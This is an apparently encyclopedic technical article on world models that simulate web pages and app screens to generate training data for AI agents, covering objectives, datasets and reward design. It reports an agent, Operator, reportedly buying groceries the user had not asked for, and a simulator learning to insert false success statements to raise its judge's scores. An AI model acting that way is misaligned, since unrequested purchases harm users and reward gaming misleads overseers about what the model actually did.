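# Learned world models of websites and software screens for generating agent training data

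## What a web or screen world model predicts, and which actions have lasting effects

A web agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that carries out tasks on web pages, such as comparing prices, filling in an application form or changing an account setting. A GUI (graphical user interface) agent does the same kind of work on phone and desktop screens. Both improve with practice, but practicing on live websites is slow, and mistakes can cost money. Some developers therefore train a second model to simulate the website. This world model, or learned simulator, takes the current page and the agent's action and predicts the next page, so the agent can practice whole sessions without using the real site.

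A click on a website can charge a card or delete a customer's records on a server the agent never sees. A model that predicts pages doesn't have to represent those events.

### The agent's loop

At each step, the agent observes the page and chooses one action. Software performs that action in a browser, and the resulting page becomes the next observation. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which describes a common toolkit for such experiments, treats this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state and the next state depends on the current state and the action. BrowserGym's environment consists of a Chromium browser and a chat window, and the Playwright software library does the clicking and typing.

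The agent in *WebFovea* (2026) works from screenshots. Its model receives the task, a text history of its earlier thoughts and actions, and the five most recent screenshots, then outputs one thought and one action aimed at pixel coordinates. A harness carries out the action in the browser and returns the result. A simulator can replace the browser because the agent receives information about it only through the harness.

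Many agents read text instead of images. A browser turns a page's markup into a tree of objects, then derives from it a second tree, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar software (*Accessibility tree*, in MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers). The accessibility tree records details such as each element's role (button, link, text box) and name. An agent receives it as an indented list. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) prints an example from GitLab, a site for managing software projects, in which the search field appears as `[130] textbox 'Search GitLab'` and the user's profile as `[201] link 'Byte Blaze'`. To open the profile, the agent writes `click('201')`.

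*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a large web world model from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists only twenty types of action. Clicks make up 77% of the actions recorded, going straight to an address 10%, typing into a field 5% and choosing from a drop-down list about 1%. The type of action doesn't show whether its effects will last, since a click can open a menu or close a bank account.

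### Replacing the site with a prediction

Xiao and colleagues define their world model as a probability distribution over the next state:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid I, h_t), \qquad h_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction the agent is following, $h_t$ is the history of every page $s$ and action $a$ so far, including the latest, and $\theta$ is the model's trained parameters. The model's prediction is a distribution because the same click can lead to more than one plausible page. The model is prompted to output the full page that follows the action, in the original format and without explanation.

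*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, uses a looser definition that covers the whole family. It defines a world model as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns text representing the next state. That text may be a complete page or just a description of what changed. Several systems predict only the change, because full pages run to thousands of words while a typical click alters a handful of elements.

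The word "state" needs some care. In Xiao and colleagues' formula it means the text of a page. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, keep it for the entire web environment, most of which no agent can see, and write the visible part separately as an observation $o$:

$$s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = \Omega(s_{t+1})$$

The function $\mathcal{T}$ represents the real site's behavior, and $\Omega$ extracts what is visible, such as the address and the page's elements. Their world model skips $s$ and predicts each visible page from the previous one, $\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid \hat{o}_t, a_t, q)$, where $q$ is the task and the hats mark predictions. Ding and colleagues call the result a "learned web server". That description fits what the agent sees, but the model computes the page from the previous page, while a real server computes it from stored data.

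To start a simulated session, developers supply a task and one real page. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, picks an action, and the world model predicts the page that follows. The agent then acts on that predicted page, and the world model uses the same page to predict the next one. This repeats until the agent stops or runs out of steps. The result is a trajectory, a sequence of pages and actions in the same form as a recording from a real browser. In DynaWeb, a model then scores the trajectory 1 if it judges that the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and training makes the policy more likely to produce trajectories like those that scored 1.

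Developers give practical reasons for building these models. Xiao and colleagues cite network delays, page loading times, limits on the number of requests, and the defences many sites have against automated visitors. Ding and colleagues add that live pages change unpredictably and sometimes fail. A working copy of a site avoids much of this. WebArena, a test suite on which both groups measure their agents, runs copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, where code determines what each click does. But each copy has to be built, and Xiao and colleagues complain that data from such closed settings covers too little of the web.

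Learning by trial and error on live sites is also dangerous, because an agent will make errors there. Ding and colleagues list unintended purchases, account changes and data submissions among them. Released agents have made such errors too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records that Operator, OpenAI's web agent, reportedly placed a $31.43 grocery order for a user who had asked only for a price comparison, despite OpenAI's stated safeguard that the agent would ask before buying. The user, Geoffrey A. Fowler of The Washington Post, explains in an account reproduced by the database that Operator could pay because he had handed over his logins for grocery delivery services, which gave access to the credit cards saved there.

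### Temporary changes, persistent changes and the commit step

Dihan and colleagues' WebOperator explores a website by trying one path, then returning to an earlier page to try another. An action that permanently changes the site can make the earlier page unreachable, so they needed to know which actions an agent can undo. They split a site's state into temporary state, such as the elements on the page, the scroll position and the open tabs, and persistent state, which covers data on the server as well as cookies and other browser storage.

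In WebOperator's scheme, scrolling and ticking a checkbox are *safe* actions because they change only temporary state. Following a link is also safe, because it discards the old page's temporary state but leaves persistent state unchanged. An action that changes persistent state is *destructive*. After a destructive action, WebOperator removes every earlier page from its search and starts again from the current one. The other two classes are *terminating*, for the decision to stop, and *invalid*, for actions that would raise an error, such as clicking a disabled button.

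It is hard to tell in advance which actions will have lasting effects. Before acting, WebOperator flags any click on a button, and any press of Enter after typing, unless the button's label suggests something harmless, like "search" or "back". After acting, it inspects the requests the browser sent. A GET request normally fetches data, while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually modify it. On WebArena's sites, this second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged. The first check can also miss actions with lasting effects, because it clears everything done by a user who has not logged in. It would therefore miss a guest checkout, and the second check could detect the purchase only after the shop had received the order.

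"Destructive" is a broad label, too. Dihan and colleagues apply it even to logging out, which does little harm. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) grade actions by how they affect people. Their annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites as SAFE, LOW or HIGH. Typing a review without submitting it is SAFE. Logging out or adding an item to a cart is LOW, because the effect is minor, reversible and confined to the user. Posting the review, sending an email and deleting an account are HIGH. The HIGH label is close to the definition of a consequential action used here: one that changes stored data, money or other people's situation and is hard or impossible to undo. Every such action has a persistent effect, but many persistent changes are trivial, so the number of "state-changing" actions in a dataset gives little indication of how many are purchases.

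Nearly all the steps in a purchase are harmless until one of them commits the buyer. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" and distinguishes an action that directly brings about an outcome from one that only sets up a condition for a later action. The commit step is the single click or key press that crosses the boundary. Developers already treat this step differently from others. For example, the safety-check instructions in *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise agents, call for human approval when the agent is about to click a button that submits a form, sends an email or makes a purchase.

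An agent may make a mistake before it takes the action that has lasting effects. If it sets the quantity to ten instead of one, for example, nobody is affected until it submits the order.

### A worked example: "Place order"

Suppose an agent is shopping for a desk lamp. The lamp costs $48 with delivery, the user's card is on file with the shop, and the checkout page shows a "Place order" button. When the agent clicks it, roughly the following happens on a typical shop's site.

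| Effect of the click | Where it takes place | What the next page shows |
|---|---|---|
| A $48 charge to the stored card | The payment company and the bank | "Total: $48.00" |
| One lamp fewer in stock | The shop's inventory database | Nothing |
| A new order record, on which the warehouse acts | The shop's order database | An order number |
| A confirmation email | The shop's mail system, then the user's inbox | "We have emailed your receipt" |

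A world model has to produce only the right-hand column. It has been trained on checkout pages and the pages that follow them, so it can write "Thank you for your order", copy the $48 from its input and make up an order number in the usual style, all without involving a real card, lamp or inbox. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) includes a prompt adapted for desktop screens from WebDreamer, an earlier system for planning with predicted pages. The prompt asks for changes on the screen, "such as the appearance of new elements", and elements that disappear or change, which doesn't cover a charge to a card.

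Predicting the next page more accurately would not be enough to reveal all of an action's lasting effects. Suppose two shops have identical checkout and confirmation pages, but one charges the card once and the other, because of a fault, charges it twice. In Ding and colleagues' notation, the two states $s_{t+1}$ differ while the observation $\Omega(s_{t+1})$ is the same, so a model that predicted the confirmation page perfectly would give the same answer for both. The difference would appear later, on the bank statement or perhaps on the shop's page of past orders.

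A world model may well get that later page right. WebWorld's model takes the whole session as input, so if the agent opens "My orders", the model can use the earlier confirmation page to list one lamp at $48. DynaWeb's model takes only the latest page, so it has no record of the order number once that page no longer shows it. A working copy of the shop writes the order to a database, and every later page draws on that row. Neither world model has a stored order that later pages must agree with. Experiments can test how well models handle such hidden state, meaning facts that affect what happens next but do not show on the current page.

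The example also shows why being able to undo an action is a poor test of whether it is harmless. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets conditions for restoring exactly what an agent changed. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent concerned must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The order fails the second condition because the customer cannot reverse a charge alone, and it fails the third as soon as the warehouse packs the lamp. A refund returns the $48 but does not recall the email, and if the lamp was the last in stock, another customer may already have gone elsewhere. On a simulated page, the agent cancels the order, the model writes "Your order has been cancelled", and the order appears to be fully undone.

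### Two separate questions

Developers claim safety as a benefit of simulation, and simulation does prevent harm during the training steps that take place inside it. Xiao and colleagues write that agents can explore without triggering unintended purchases, form submissions or changes to data, and they are right because simulated actions never reach a real site. This protection does not depend on the quality of the world model's predictions. It does not cover gathering pages from real sites to train the world model, or the finished agent's work on real sites afterwards.

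The other question is whether an agent trained on predicted pages behaves correctly when its clicks have real effects. That depends a good deal on the quality of the predictions, and probably on the type of mistake. An agent could learn from text alone to avoid a mistake like Operator's grocery order. The task was to compare prices, and the trajectory would contain a confirmation page, so a judge model given both could mark the attempt as a failure without knowing anything about the card.

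A double order is harder for a world model to predict. If the page responds slowly and the agent clicks "Place order" again, a real shop may charge $96 for two lamps. A world model may instead generate the same confirmation page again, so the judge sees a successful purchase and the agent learns that clicking twice does no harm. A declined card raises a similar problem. The real site would refuse the payment, and the agent should stop and tell the user. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that WebWorld tends to generate overly optimistic outcomes that cater to the agent's action, and at a checkout that tendency would favour the confirmation page. They recommend additional safety checks before deploying agents trained this way in high-stakes settings.

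## How world models of web pages are trained

Most web world models begin as ordinary language models. Developers collect transitions from browsers, each consisting of a page, an action and the page that followed, and adjust the model's parameters until its predictions resemble the recorded results. Whether a simulated checkout ever declines a card, for example, depends on the recorded sessions and on what developers trained the model to predict. Developers must choose how much of the next page the model should generate, how much of the session it should take as input, and whether training is worthwhile when a general model can already estimate what a click will do.

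### The whole page or only the change

A model that writes the whole next page is the most convenient simulator because the agent can act on its output directly, but most of that output is copied from the current page. *Region4Web* (2026) measured the share of page elements that each action added or removed while an agent stayed on the same page. In 52.9% of steps, the action added or removed no elements, and in 74.4% it added or removed less than 5% of them.

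*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposed training the model to predict only what an action changes on the page. The accessibility trees in the data averaged about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and a model that mostly repeats the old page learns little about the action. A matching algorithm paired each element of the old page with its counterpart on the new one. A program then listed the elements that the action had updated, deleted or added, and a language model turned that list into a plain description, which became the training target. An agent that used the predictions to choose between possible actions completed 22.0% of 200 tasks when the model predicted change descriptions and 14.5% when it predicted full pages.

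That test favours short descriptions, since the agent only had to compare outcomes. To continue a simulated session, it needs a page with something to click. DynaWeb therefore works in two steps. The model first describes the change, then applies the description to the current page and writes out the result, pruning it if it is long. Ding and colleagues train only the first step. Each recorded transition adds this amount to the loss:

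$$-\log p_\phi(r \mid x) \; - \; \log p_\phi(\Delta \mid x, r), \qquad x = (I, o_t, a_t)$$

The input $x$ combines the instruction, the current page and the action. The model produces reasoning $r$, then a description of the change $\Delta$. For training, a larger language model, GPT-oss-120b, wrote both $r$ and $\Delta$ after seeing the real pages before and after the action. The second step, which turns the description into a page, relies on the model's general ability to follow instructions. A correct description could still lead to a faulty page, such as one that shows a new quantity next to the old total.

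Both approaches take the training target from what the two pages display, so neither a full page nor a change description includes the fall in the shop's stock.

### What the model reads, and whether to train it at all

DynaWeb's model reads only the latest page, as do three of the earlier trained models that Xiao and colleagues compare with WebWorld. Processing one page takes little compute, and one page is usually enough to predict what a menu will show, but the model can't use information that appeared only on earlier pages.

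Reading the whole session solves that problem but uses many tokens. WebWorld's training sequences hold at most 20,000 tokens, and five pages of the length that Chae and colleagues measured would fill a sequence. The longest sessions collected for WebWorld have thirty steps, so they fit only if their pages are much shorter.

Developers can also skip training and prompt a general model to simulate the website. This worked poorly in 2024, when Chae and colleagues gave four leading models a page, an action and two candidate next pages. The models picked the right one 54.75% of the time on average, little better than guessing. General models have improved a great deal since. On Xiao and colleagues' own benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched the largest WebWorld model without special training. A smaller dedicated model is still attractive for simulating very large numbers of steps, because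 it costs less to run.

Li and colleagues recommend training a world model when developers can collect enough transitions, since a prompted model is limited to what its original training covered. When developers can write down a site's rules, Li and colleagues prefer to have a language model write a program that computes each new state. Such a program can store an order, as a working copy of an online shop does, but developers need a separate program for each site.

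### WebWorld's objective and data

WebWorld predicts full pages from the full session. Xiao and colleagues start from Qwen3 language models, in sizes from 8 to 32 billion parameters. For a recorded trajectory of $T$ steps, the loss is

$$\ell = -\Big[\log P_\theta(s_1 \mid I, h_0) + \log P_\theta(s_2 \mid I, h_1) + \dots + \log P_\theta(s_T \mid I, h_{T-1})\Big]$$

with one term for each page the model has to predict. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the recordings. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the page that actually came next. A language model computes that probability token by token, so each logarithm is itself a sum with one term per token. The formula gives no extra weight to the tokens that matter. The word "declined" on a payment page counts for no more than a menu label of the same length.

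The formula also trains the model to predict each outcome about as often as it occurs in the records. Suppose the data contained 100 orders placed from checkout pages that look alike, and 97 went through while 3 failed because the card was declined. The loss would be lowest for a model that gave the confirmation page a probability of 97%. An agent practising on that model would see a declined card in about 3 of every 100 orders. It would never see one if developers set the model to always output the most likely page. WebWorld's records may contain few orders of either kind, because most of its exploration prompts forbid payments.

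Xiao and colleagues collected the records at three levels:

- **Random crawling.** A program visited sites listed in two large text collections, one English and one Chinese, that developers use to train language models. On each site it took 3 to 10 random actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a field or choosing from a list.
- **Autonomous exploration.** Language-model agents invented their own goals and pursued them for up to 30 steps. One prompt told them to build up chains of dependent actions, such as choosing a size, then a colour, then adding the item to the cart, and to backtrack when they reached a dead end. The aim was to create data on which a model without memory would fail.
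- **Set tasks.** A language model proposed tasks such as booking a flight, then varied and reworded them. Agents attempted the tasks, and the developers kept only the successful attempts.

Xiao and colleagues describe the result as more than a million real-world trajectories, but their own breakdown shows something more mixed.

| Type of data | Items | Share of items | Share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|
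| Random crawling of live sites | 293,511 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Autonomous exploration of live sites | 38,356 | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| Set tasks | 94,001 | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Open-source agent recordings | 37,568 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Sessions converted to other formats | 47,855 | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| Chat, question answering and page descriptions | 547,758 | 51.7% | 11.0% |

More than half of the 1.06 million items are chat, question-answering and page-description data. Xiao and colleagues include the chat so that the model doesn't lose its general language ability. Only about 332,000 items are trajectories that a crawler or exploring agent recorded on live sites. That figure excludes the set tasks. In their breakdown of the data, Xiao and colleagues label these tasks as synthetic and not from real websites, but they write in the text that agents carried them out on the corresponding sites.

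Crawled and explored sessions make up 64% of the dataset by file size, a larger share than by item count. File size is probably the better guide to what shaped the model, because the loss adds up over tokens. But that 64% is uneven, as about 58,000 crawls of Chinese sites take up more than a third of the entire dataset.

The developers converted some of the sessions into other formats so that WebWorld wouldn't depend on a single page format. A parser uses the indentation of an accessibility tree to determine how the elements are nested. Separate generators then write the same tree as HTML, XML, Markdown or the format of the Playwright browser library. This teaches the model new notation but no new facts about websites. For example, an HTML page rebuilt from an accessibility tree lacks the scripts that the original page used to send an order to the server.

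### A thousand examples of reasoning

The recorded sessions show what happened after each action but not why. Xiao and colleagues therefore add a short second training stage on 1,000 transitions with written reasoning about the page, the user's intention and the likely change. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the first stage took four days on sixteen A100 GPUs, and the second took two hours on eight.

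They tested this recipe with different numbers of reasoning examples, scoring each version from 0 to 1 on the average of factual accuracy and realism. With the first stage, the model scored 0.535 with 500 examples, 0.561 with 1,000, 0.537 with 2,000 and 0.552 with 10,000. The original Qwen3 model, trained without the first stage, scored 0.403 with 1,000 examples and 0.510 with 10,000.

The experiment provides good evidence for the first stage but much weaker evidence for the second, because it didn't test a model that went through the first stage and received no reasoning examples. The scores also rise and fall as examples are added, so 1,000 may not be a real optimum. The second stage did clearly shorten the model's outputs, by about half. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as the model leaving out redundant parts of the page, which would move WebWorld some way from generating full pages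 towards generating pruned ones.

### Qwen-AgentWorld: training on ten million trajectories

Four months after WebWorld, the Qwen team released a much larger system. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two models, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, that simulate seven kinds of environment: web pages, Android phones, desktop computers, command-line terminals, software projects, web search and calls to external tools. The training data contains more than 10 million interaction trajectories. Some come from browsers, virtual machines and other environments the team runs itself, some from public logs, and some from agents the team had trained for other purposes.

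For web pages and other screens, the team removes every turn in which the page looks the same before and after the action. Slow loading causes most of these, and a model trained on them would learn to copy the old page whatever the agent did. But the filter also removes turns in which the site did not respond to the click or saved something in the background. WebWorld applies a similar filter, so both models have few examples from which to learn that clicking a button sometimes has no visible effect.

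The first stage, continued pretraining, uses the same next-token objective as WebWorld and adds texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, because simulating a hospital's software takes some medical knowledge. To keep the model from wasting effort on trivial responses, the team compares the set of words in each action, $W_{act}$, with the set in the response, $W_{obs}$:

$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{|W_{act} \cap W_{obs}|}{|W_{act}|}, \qquad \text{Novelty} = \frac{|W_{obs} \setminus W_{act}|}{|W_{obs}|}$$

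A response that mostly repeats the action has high overlap and low novelty, and only 5% of its tokens count towards the loss. A short response of new words, such as "sent" after a command to send an email, counts in full. This method helps more with tool calls than with web pages, because an action like `click('201')` shares almost no words with the page that follows. Nearly the whole page therefore counts as novel, even if only one line differs from the previous page.

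In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reason before it predicts. A general reasoning model made three attempts at each of 10,250 predictions. A judge model kept the best attempt at each if it met a minimum score, which left 7,094 examples, 1,605 of them from the web.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce predictions that earn high rewards. A judge model gives each prediction a score from 1 to 5 each for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the reward is the sum, between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a program also checks whether the prediction is correct and awards 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's scores and the program's in a ratio of nine to one.

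This fidelity reward gives false predictions credit for looking good. If the judge deducted points only for factuality, a well-made confirmation page for a payment that actually failed would still score 21 out of 25. A correct "card declined" page would score four points higher, but very poor formatting would also lose a page four points. During training of the smaller model, factuality improved more than any other dimension, by 11.3%, yet remained the lowest-scoring of the five throughout.

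The team tried two simpler rewards and rejected them. In the first, the judge decided whether the new prediction or one from an earlier version of the model was closer to the real response, and the model learned slowly. In the second, the judge decided whether the prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment. The model hardly learned at all, because the judge often rejected predictions that were nearly identical to the real response. The plausibility test is also weak for checkouts, because a confirmation and a refusal are both plausible.

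The model also learned to raise its scores by inserting statements such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, without making them more accurate. In a simulated shop, such a statement would tell an agent that a failed order had gone through. The team responded by requiring exact matches wherever the correct response is fully determined, and by separating the predicted response from the rest of the model's output before judging. The checking programs also help because these statements don't affect their results, but they cover only part of the data.

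### Comparing meanings instead of words

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) presents a cheaper reward that needs no judge. The method trains a single model, which first learns to predict what its actions will do and then serves as the agent. A separate embedding model $E$ converts the predicted state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ and the real one $s_{t+1}$ into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The reward is all or nothing:

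$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}_{t+1}), E(s_{t+1})\big) < \tau_d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau_d$ sets how close a prediction must be to count as correct. It is 0.2 in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 0.4 for the replies of simulated customers in τ²-Bench, a customer-service test. The model makes several predictions for the same transition, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Before this training begins, the researchers discard about 90% of the transitions that a briefly trained model already predicts well.

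They object that token prediction penalises a correct answer worded differently. "There is a mug on the table" and "On the table you see a mug" mean the same thing but match poorly token by token. Token prediction also damaged the model's existing knowledge more than the embedding reward did. After training on ALFWorld, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by 10.1 points with token prediction and by 2.4 with the embedding reward.

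They object to judge models because these can be unreliable and sometimes reward answers that merely exploit their weaknesses. In ALFWorld, the trained agent completed 32.6% of tasks with the embedding reward, 14.5% with a judge that answered yes or no, and 3.6% with a judge that gave partial credit. The untrained model completed 13.0%. The Qwen team's system divides the judgement into five parts, adds checking programs and trains much larger models, so these results don't show that the team was wrong to use a judge.

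The embedding reward can overlook a missing or incorrect field in structured data, which its developers acknowledge and which is a serious weakness for purchases. In τ²-Bench, they instead scored the responses of software tools by word overlap. They also replaced the stored values in those responses with data types so that the model wouldn't memorise customers' details. The target therefore shows only that a field contains a number, so charges of $48 and $96 look the same. The main experiments do not include web pages, where prices and quantities are ordinary text among thousands of other words.

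Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, question whether better prediction explains the agents' improvement. They repeated the training in ALFWorld with the correct next states, with real states taken from the wrong transitions, and with rewards decided by a coin flip. Single-attempt success rose from 11.5% to 37.3%, 34.6% and 30.4% respectively. The original researchers had also run a control that rewarded only correct formatting, and it barely helped. The two results may be compatible, because once every prediction is correctly formatted, all predictions earn the same reward and training has no basis for favouring one over another, whereas coin flips continue to give predictions different rewards.

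For a simulator, prediction accuracy matters more than the agent's success. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, Che and colleagues found that training on the correct states raised prediction accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7%, while training with coin-flip rewards left it at 33.9%. The embedding reward therefore teaches prediction, but an agent's improvement after such training is weak evidence that it has learned to predict.

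### Judging a prediction by its use

A page can be close to the real one in both words and meaning and still omit the one product the agent was looking for. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) therefore asks that the predicted page lead the agent to act as it would on the real page:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid h_t, \hat{s}_t) = \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, s_t)$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible action. Many agents don't reveal these probabilities, so the training method uses the next action in the recording instead. As Li and colleagues explain it, a fixed reference agent estimates how likely that action is after the predicted page and after the real one, and the reward shrinks as the two estimates move apart. The result depends on how careful the reference agent is. If it would stop at any confirmation page, whether the page listed one lamp or two, the double order would cost the world model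 nothing.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) criticises both of the usual training targets, because a short summary can omit the important change and a full page can make it hard to find. Its training method doesn't prescribe a format for the prediction. A judge model receives the prediction and two real pages, one produced by the action in question and the other by a different action on the same starting page. The world model earns a reward if the judge can tell which page the prediction describes. The researchers built these pairs from recorded sessions on WebArena's copied sites, where they found 7,730 pages on which agents had taken different actions.

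Predictions of this kind help an agent compare actions, but the agent may not be able to continue a session from them. The pairs can teach a model to distinguish the result of "Place order" from the result of "Edit cart". However, they never compare an accepted payment with a declined one after the same click, so training doesn't reward the model for telling those outcomes apart, even though the difference matters at the commit step.

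## How world models of phone and desktop screens are trained

Recordings of phone use mostly consist of screenshots and tap positions, so a world model of a phone can't simply continue a page's text as WebWorld does. Developers first have to choose whether the model will predict the next screen as an image, code that draws the image, a short list of labels and positions, or a vector (a list of numbers) that only another model can use.

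The choice affects which mistakes the model makes. Suppose an agent tidying files on a phone taps the bin icon beside "Invoice March". The app opens a dialog headed "Delete permanently?", with the line "Invoice March can't be recovered" and two buttons, "Cancel" and "Delete". Tapping "Delete" permanently deletes the file, so the dialog is the agent's last chance to notice that it has picked the wrong one. If the model garbles the text, the agent can't tell what it is confirming, but developers can easily spot the fault and discard the screen. If the model writes "Invoice April", or deletes the file without showing a dialog, the screen looks normal but the agent's tap has a different effect.

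### Drawing the pixels

The most direct method is to generate the next screenshot as an image. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (Koh, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes ViMo as the first visual world model for phones. ViMo uses a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step. Such models often draw illegible text, so ViMo handles the words separately. Text-recognition software finds the words, a program covers them with boxes, and GPT-4o filters the covered regions. A custom diffusion model then draws the next screen, and two more calls to GPT-4o fill in the new text. Each screen takes 160 seconds, including 38 seconds for the locally run models.

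In the deletion example, ViMo's words should be readable, but it could make more serious mistakes. GPT-4o could supply the wrong file name, and the diffusion model could leave out the dialog, leaving nowhere to put the warning.

General image editors often fail at the more basic task of predicting a screen that is consistent with the action. Koh and colleagues tested two, and judge models rated only 13.4% of Qwen-Image-Edit's predictions and 25.8% of Emu3.5's as consistent. Emu3.5 still scored 70.5% for visual similarity to the real next screen, about the same as a specialised model whose predictions were consistent 74.9% of the time. Many actions change the screen so little that a copy of the current screen gets a high similarity score.

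Training on phone screens doesn't necessarily stop a model from copying the current screen. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, found that a diffusion model built for phones did this even when the real action opened a different app. After a tap on the bin icon, for example, a copied screen would still list the deleted file.

### Describing the change, then drawing it

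Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, split the prediction into two steps for Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint:

$$\Delta_t = f_{\text{text}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = f_{\text{image}}(s_t, \Delta_t)$$

Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, takes the screenshot $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ and generates a description $\Delta_t$ of what will change. Qwen-Image-Edit then edits the old screenshot to match the description. The image model doesn't receive the action, so if the description omits a dialog, the image model is unlikely to draw one.

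The training data is small: 2,876 transitions, with another 339 for testing, from recordings of agents that completed their tasks in real Office applications. Guan and colleagues discarded pairs in which the screen didn't change. GPT-5 looked at the screenshots before and after each action and wrote a reference description, $\Delta_t^{\text{GT}}$. The two models have separate losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log p(\Delta_t^{\text{GT}} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert_2^2$$

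The image loss is the squared difference between predicted and real pixels. Like WebWorld's token loss, it gives no extra weight to a warning.

Reinforcement learning then refines the text model. A judge compares each description with GPT-5's reference description, and the reward falls if the model's description is more than 25% longer or shorter than the reference. The judge scores eight aspects, including the main editing area, the toolbar and the status bar, but has no category for dialogs. If it counted a dialog as part of the main editing area, leaving the dialog out would lower the score by at most 1.5 of the 8 points.

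Supervised training raised the judge's average score for descriptions from 0.603 to 0.683, and reinforcement learning added only 0.005. The predicted screenshots improved more. Their text score, where 1 is best, was 0.307 when the untrained image editor worked from the action itself, 0.597 when it worked from the untrained text model's description, and 0.716 when both models were trained. This score compares the meanings of the words that recognition software finds on the predicted and actual screens, so showing "Invoice April" in place of "Invoice March" would probably lower it very little.

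Guan and colleagues also tested whether the predictions help an agent choose an action. The agent proposed five, saw a prediction for each and picked one. The table shows the percentage of the 339 test cases in which its choice matched the recorded action.

| Agent | No prediction | Description only | Trained image model | GPT-Image-1.5 | Trained image model plus description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
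| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0 | 41.0 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 41.9 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 46.3 | 47.2 | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2 | 40.1 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 36.5 |

The trained image model raised all four agents' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, or about two to ten cases. The possible gain was limited because the agent's five proposals did not include the recorded action in 115 to 159 cases. Every agent did worse with the image and description together than with the image alone. Guan and colleagues suspect that the two sometimes conflicted, as they would if the description named one file and the image showed another.

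Guan and colleagues conclude that agents gain more from structural facts, such as the appearance of a dropdown menu, than from visual accuracy. The results in the table don't support this well, though it is plausible, since a dialog may cover a small part of the screen but change everything the agent can do next. If structural facts mattered most, the description alone should have helped about as much as the picture, but it helped all four agents less. The comparison with GPT-Image-1.5 is also weak evidence. Guan and colleagues say that their model guided agents better despite lower visual fidelity, but their image-quality results don't include GPT-Image-1.5. Both image models also worked from the same descriptions, so the difference between them must come from how they drew the screens.

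A smaller test on 100 cases gave mixed results. GPT-4.1-mini did better with descriptions than with pictures (44.7% against 43.2%), while Gemini did worse with descriptions (44.3% against 47.0%). The structural explanation is still a reasonable hypothesis.

### Writing code that draws the screen

A language model can avoid most illegible text by writing the next screen as HTML and leaving a browser to draw it. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Code2World*, train a model of this kind:

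$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = R\big(M_\theta(s_t, a_t, g)\big)$$

The model $M_\theta$ takes the current screenshot $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the user's goal $g$ as input and generates HTML code. The browser $R$ renders the code as an image. A red circle on the input screenshot marks where the user tapped.

AndroidControl is a public collection of recordings of people carrying out tasks in Android apps. The recordings lacked clean HTML, so GPT-5 wrote it from the screenshots, replacing photographs with captioned grey boxes. If a rendered page scored below 0.9 for similarity to the original screenshot, GPT-5 revised it once, and the developers dropped pages that still fell short. This left more than 80,000 pairs of screens and actions. The developers used 70% of the data to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to reproduce the code token by token, on a machine with eight H20 GPUs.

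The remaining 30% went to reinforcement learning with two equally weighted rewards. For the visual reward, a judge model compares the predicted screen with the real one. For the action reward, it checks whether the predicted change makes sense given the old screen and the action. The share of predictions judged to follow from the action rose from 59.2% for the original model to 78.5% after supervised training. Adding only the visual reward barely changed this share (78.9%), while adding only the action reward raised it to 88.2%. Using both raised it to 94.3%, just above GPT-5's 94.0%.

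The action judge has no access to the actual outcome, so it can't tell which of several plausible results is correct. A tap on a bin icon, for example, could open a warning, delete the file at once or move it to a recycling folder. The visual judge would probably notice a missing dialog, but its instructions on text concern appearance, such as length, density and line breaks. It could therefore miss an error like "Invoice April" in place of "Invoice March", which is the same length.

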